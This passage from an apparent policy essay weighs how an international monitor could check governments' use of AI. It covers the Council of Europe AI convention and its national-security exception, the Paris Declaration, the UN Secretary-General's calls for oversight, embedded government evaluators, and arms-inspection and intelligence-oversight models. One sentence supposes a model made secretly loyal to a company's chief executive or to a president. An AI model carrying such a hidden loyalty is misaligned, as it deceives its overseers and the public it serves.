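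The convention is not in force, however. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatures two years later. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, only the European Union had ratified it by October 2026. The Council of Europe explains that the convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, provided that at least three of the five are from Council of Europe member states. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

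The signatories include Georgia and the United States, which have both recently made election observers' work harder. Azerbaijan, Turkey, Russia and China have not signed.

Article 3 of the convention also contains a large exception. A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. Those security activities are still supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions, so a government that spied on the opposition could not properly rely on the exception. But the government would be the first to decide what counts as national security, and it could refuse to give a monitor the information needed to dispute that decision.

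Governments have used this argument before. Two years after the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, Hannah Neumann, a German member, accused EU states of using national security as a pretext to block progress (Neumann, in *Two years after PEGA*). The inquiry's chair, Jeroen Lenaers, had told Euronews (2023) that the member states had not really cooperated with it.

A Conference of the Parties will track how states apply the convention. It is made up of government representatives, so it looks more like the OSCE's Permanent Council than the Venice Commission, whose members serve as individuals. States must set up independent oversight at home. They must also report to the Conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. A monitor could start from these reports and compare them with contracts, court cases and testimony.

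The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a political declaration, so it could have been easier to extend to governments' own conduct. Six governments and ten companies signed it at first, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the number of heads of state and government at 18.

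The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) mainly concerns the safety of the most advanced models. Developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but they can easily decide that testing is not appropriate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

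None of the specific commitments covers how governments use AI on their own citizens. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help an engineer who discovers that a company is hiding a danger. But an official who wanted to report the interior minister would have to trust a channel that the minister's own government had set up.

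On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was mostly thinking of companies. He said power is moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

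He has a good case, since a few companies do control the most capable systems. But oversight of companies can strengthen the governments that carry it out. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators might well discover that a company had made a model secretly loyal to its chief executive. But if the White House had asked for a model loyal to the president, they would be reporting to the government that had ordered it.

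Evaluators employed by a government do not check that government. They would also know about unreleased models before legislators, judges or the opposition. Congress could lessen this problem by having them report to members of both parties or to a court, which would make them more like intelligence overseers.

These instruments would give a monitor some useful material, such as national reports, published test results and perhaps accounts from a few whistleblowers, but none would give it the right to examine how a government uses AI to stay in power.

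### Are arms inspection and intelligence oversight better models?

Somebody designing this monitor without knowing about ODIHR would probably look first at intelligence oversight, where overseers with security clearance can read secret files. Election observers have never been able to do that. Arms inspection is the other obvious model, because some inspectors have a treaty right to enter a site and measure what they find. On this view, election observation is the wrong precedent because it depends on open evidence. A monitor modelled on it would report thoroughly on the use of AI in benefit claims but find out almost nothing about its use by the police. It could also do harm by reassuring people about a government whose most dangerous systems it had never seen.

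This criticism is largely right about secret systems, as the invented case shows. But both of the other models have serious weaknesses when the incumbent is the suspect.

Intelligence overseers are usually national bodies, so the government or its parliamentary majority can weaken them. Members of the European Parliament (2023) concluded that the Hungarian and Polish governments of the time had dismantled independent oversight, and that Poland had used Pegasus as part of a system to watch the opposition and other critics.

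Overseers can also become too friendly with the people they oversee. TASZ (2025), a submission to the European Court of Human Rights by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, drew on a 2015 Venice Commission report to warn that judges who authorise surveillance for a long time may come to treat authorisation as a formality. Legal access doesn't guarantee that overseers know what to look for. Belgium's intelligence oversight committee had to announce an inquiry to find out whether the country's services used Pegasus-type software.

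A government can switch the same chips from detecting tax fraud to identifying dissidents within a day, so arms inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would not learn how they were being used. States also accept arms inspections largely because they want their rivals inspected too. They fear a rival's missiles much more than its treatment of its own opposition, so they would have less reason to bargain for access to monitor how it uses AI at home.

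The monitor would face difficulties from both the technology and the incumbent. For the technical difficulties, the experience of arms inspectors and intelligence overseers is more useful than ODIHR's. The incumbent can withhold an invitation, bring in friendly experts, block a budget or change the wording of a law. Election observers and the Venice Commission have met all of these tactics, and none depends on what the monitor is examining.

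The models can also work together. Foreign lawyers will not get to read an intelligence service's files, but they can examine the body that does. They could ask who appoints its members, how many technical experts it employs and how often it has refused a request. If it had approved all of the last 3,000 requests, that might only be because the services were very careful about what they asked for, but the government would at least have to explain the figure if it were published.
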